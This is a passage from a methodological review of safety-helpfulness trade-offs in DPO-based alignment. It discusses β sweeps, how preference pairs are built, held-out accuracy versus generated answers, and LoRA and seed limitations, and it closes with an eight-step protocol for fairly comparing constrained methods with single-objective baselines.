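Huang and colleagues trained safety-only models at β = 0.01 and β = 0.1, and a helpfulness-only model at β = 0.1. Their plots of judged scores show the safety-only model at β = 0.01, although MoCAN uses β = 0.1. In theory, safety-only training at β = 0.01 puts as much weight on safety as λ = 10 does at β = 0.1. MoCAN's curve stops at λ = 2, so no plotted MoCAN model closely matches this baseline. The comparison is fair in that a low β gives the baseline its best chance of a high safety score, and both methods used the same learning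 rate, number of epochs and other main training settings. But the low β probably also makes the baseline less helpful, and the safety-only model at β = 0.1 might have landed closer to MoCAN's curve.

In Plaut's results, the size of the trade-off depended on β. Averaged over four starting models and two evaluators, safety-only training at β = 0.1 raised safety by 0.83 points on the 3-point scale and lowered helpfulness by 0.53. At β = 0.05, it raised safety by 1.05 and lowered helpfulness by 0.73. Halving β increased the safety gain by about a quarter and the helpfulness loss by nearly two-fifths.

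A fair sweep would train each single-objective model at about five values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, with several random seeds. It would report each model's safety and helpfulness scores and its KL divergence from the reference model, because the same β can have different effects under different training settings. Huang and colleagues' learning rate, for example, was ten times Plaut's. The constrained method should get the same number of training runs, because the best of 20 runs will usually beat a single run even if the methods are equally good.

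The sweep also provides a stricter version of the coin-flip line. A developer can mix any two models, such as a helpfulness-only model at β = 0.03 and a safety-only model at β = 0.3, so a method has to beat the outer edge of all such mixtures.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies a similar design to other methods. For a safety task on BeaverTails prompts, it tunes two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, over many settings and reports the run of each with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It compares them with best-of-N, which samples up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO and GRPO fell short of it. The paper leaves out DPO because DPO has no explicit reward model, though a reward model could have scored DPO's answers afterwards.

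No work on constrained alignment seems to include a full sweep of both DPO baselines. Plaut comes closest, with two values of β, three seeds and two sizes of trainable add-on. Compute is not a serious obstacle for models of this size. At the 15 GPU-hours per model that Huang and colleagues report, training both baselines at five values of β, with three seeds per value, would take 450 GPU-hours, or about 19 days on one GPU.

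The meaning of "safety-only" also varies between papers. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) compares DPO-S and DPO-H with MoCAN and PeCAN, but builds DPO-S from safe/unsafe labels instead of the safety ranking. These labels cannot rank two unsafe answers, so this baseline should learn less from such pairs. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this could make it stronger than the usual baseline.

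### Generated answers and held-out pairs

Studies even disagree about whether helpfulness-only training makes a model less safe. Kim and colleagues sampled answers and found that a smaller share were safe after training. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) did not sample answers but used held-out pairs, each with a safer and a less safe answer. They report the share of pairs on which training made the safer answer more probable relative to the other, with 50% as the neutral point. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, as well as PKU-SafeRLHF.

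| Study | Training pairs | Safety measure | Before | After helpfulness-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Safe answers (Beaver) | 45.5% | 37.6% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF | Held-out pairs | 50.0% | 73.5% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Held-out pairs | 50.0% | 41.1% |
| Plaut, β = 0.1 | ToolEmu, GPT-5 mini labels | Qwen 3 score (0–3) | 1.57 | 1.78 |
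| Plaut, β = 0.1 | ToolEmu, Qwen 3 labels | GPT-5 mini score (0–3) | 1.13 | 1.15 |

The best-supported explanation is how the pairs were constructed. Bhandari and colleagues used the same starting model, β and measure for both datasets, yet the effects on safety were opposite. In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from largely separate prompts, with less than 1% overlap. In their PKU-SafeRLHF sample, the preferred answers in the helpfulness pairs are mostly benign, so training on helpfulness also teaches some safety.

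That sample is probably easier than the usual one. After safety-only training, the model shifted towards the safer answer on 95.6% of held-out pairs, whereas the v1.0 cost model ranks only about three-quarters of such pairs correctly. Human rankings of two similarly unsafe answers should be harder to predict than that. Bhandari and colleagues note that many of their harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal-style answer with a clearly unsafe one, which would explain the high figure.

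Kim and colleagues' experiments support the same explanation with generated answers. When they removed every pair whose more helpful answer was unsafe, helpfulness-only training raised the share of safe answers slightly above the reference model's instead of lowering it. The choice of pairs alone can therefore reverse the effect, whichever measure one uses.

The measure may exaggerate the difference. Suppose the untrained model is $e^{20}$ times as likely to give one unsafe answer as one safe answer, and training reduces this factor to $e^{16}$. Bhandari and colleagues' accuracy counts the pair as a success, but the model will still almost always choose the unsafe answer over the safe one. The average shift they measured on PKU-SafeRLHF was a factor of $e^{4.4}$ after helpfulness-only training, close to the $e^4$ in this example, compared with $e^{47}$ after safety-only training. A model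 could therefore reach an accuracy of 73.5% with little or no change in what it writes.

Other work confirms that how well a model fits the preference pairs does not reliably predict how it behaves. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model safer with DPO, none of which stopped it complying with harmful requests. It concludes that DPO's training metrics measure a choice between two given texts, while the first token the model generates largely determines whether it complies. Razin and colleagues likewise saw refusals collapse while the DPO loss fell.

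*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) also points to the importance of an answer's opening words. After DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety ranking, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 45.2% of AdvBench requests safely. A variant called POET, which cuts both answers in a pair to the length of the shorter one, raised this to 82.1%. The paper attributes the improvement to safe and unsafe answers usually diverging early.

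Ordinary DPO reached 78.3% on the same test when it started from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters). The starting model clearly affects a safety-only baseline's final score, but some of the 33-point gap may have existed before DPO. The starting model's effect is harder to isolate for helpfulness-only training. Kim and colleagues started with a fine-tuned Alpaca model that often gave unsafe answers, and Bhandari and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through safety training, but the two studies also used different preference pairs and measures.

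Plaut's two rows show that scoring generated answers doesn't guarantee agreement either. Plaut scored each model with the evaluator that had not labelled its training data. This prevents a model from scoring well by learning its labeller's quirks, but the labels and the scoring evaluator both differ between the rows, so either could explain the different safety gains. Helpfulness-only training hardly changed average helpfulness in either row. Plaut has not ruled out that this training was ineffective, in which case its small effect on safety would be uninformative.

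A study would need to measure held-out accuracy and generated answers on the same trained models to separate these causes. Until then, it is best to judge a model's behaviour from its generated answers and to treat held-out accuracy as evidence of what it has learned about the pairs.

### Small models and few runs

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some of them several years old. Huang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test larger ones, though they expect their method to scale without difficulty. In newer models that already refuse most harmful requests, safety-only training can add less safety and helpfulness-only training can remove more, so the gap between the two baselines could widen or narrow. The results also depend on the task. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested scored poorly on ToolEmu's safety measure, although their developers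 had trained many of them for safety in chat.

Nearly all these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change training can make. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used rank 8. Plaut found almost the same trade-off at ranks 16 and 64 ($R^2$ of 0.77 and 0.75), but could not train all the weights because of memory limits. If LoRA restricts the baselines and the constrained method equally, their order may stay the same when all the weights are trained, even if their scores change.

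The small number of runs is a more immediate problem. Bhandari and colleagues used one seed. Zhang and colleagues tried three seeds for a single margin and saw similar trends, but those seeds changed the answers used to update λ, so they do not cover every source of variation. Plaut used three seeds throughout, each with a different train-test split of the tasks, and computed confidence intervals that also reflect differences between tasks and evaluators. The experiments took about 400 GPU-days for models that Plaut describes as far from the state of the art.

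### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Start every method from the same reference model and the same pairs. State whether the safety order comes from human rankings, safe/unsafe labels or a scorer.
2. If the constrained method learns from a scorer, train a second set of single-objective baselines on that scorer's labels.
3. Train each baseline at about five values of β with at least three seeds. Give the constrained method as many runs, and choose settings on validation data, not on the test set.
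4. Sample answers to harmful and harmless prompts. Report average scores, the share of unsafe answers, both refusal rates and the KL divergence from the reference model.
5. Use a scorer or judge that supplied no training labels. Keep safety out of the helpfulness prompt and helpfulness out of the safety prompt, then check how strongly the two scores correlate on a varied sample of answers.
6. Show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and report ties separately.
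7. Plot the outer edge of all coin-flip mixtures of the baselines. Report how far the constrained method lies beyond it, with intervals that include variation between training runs.
8. Repeat the main comparison on a larger, more recent model, even if only at the best settings.
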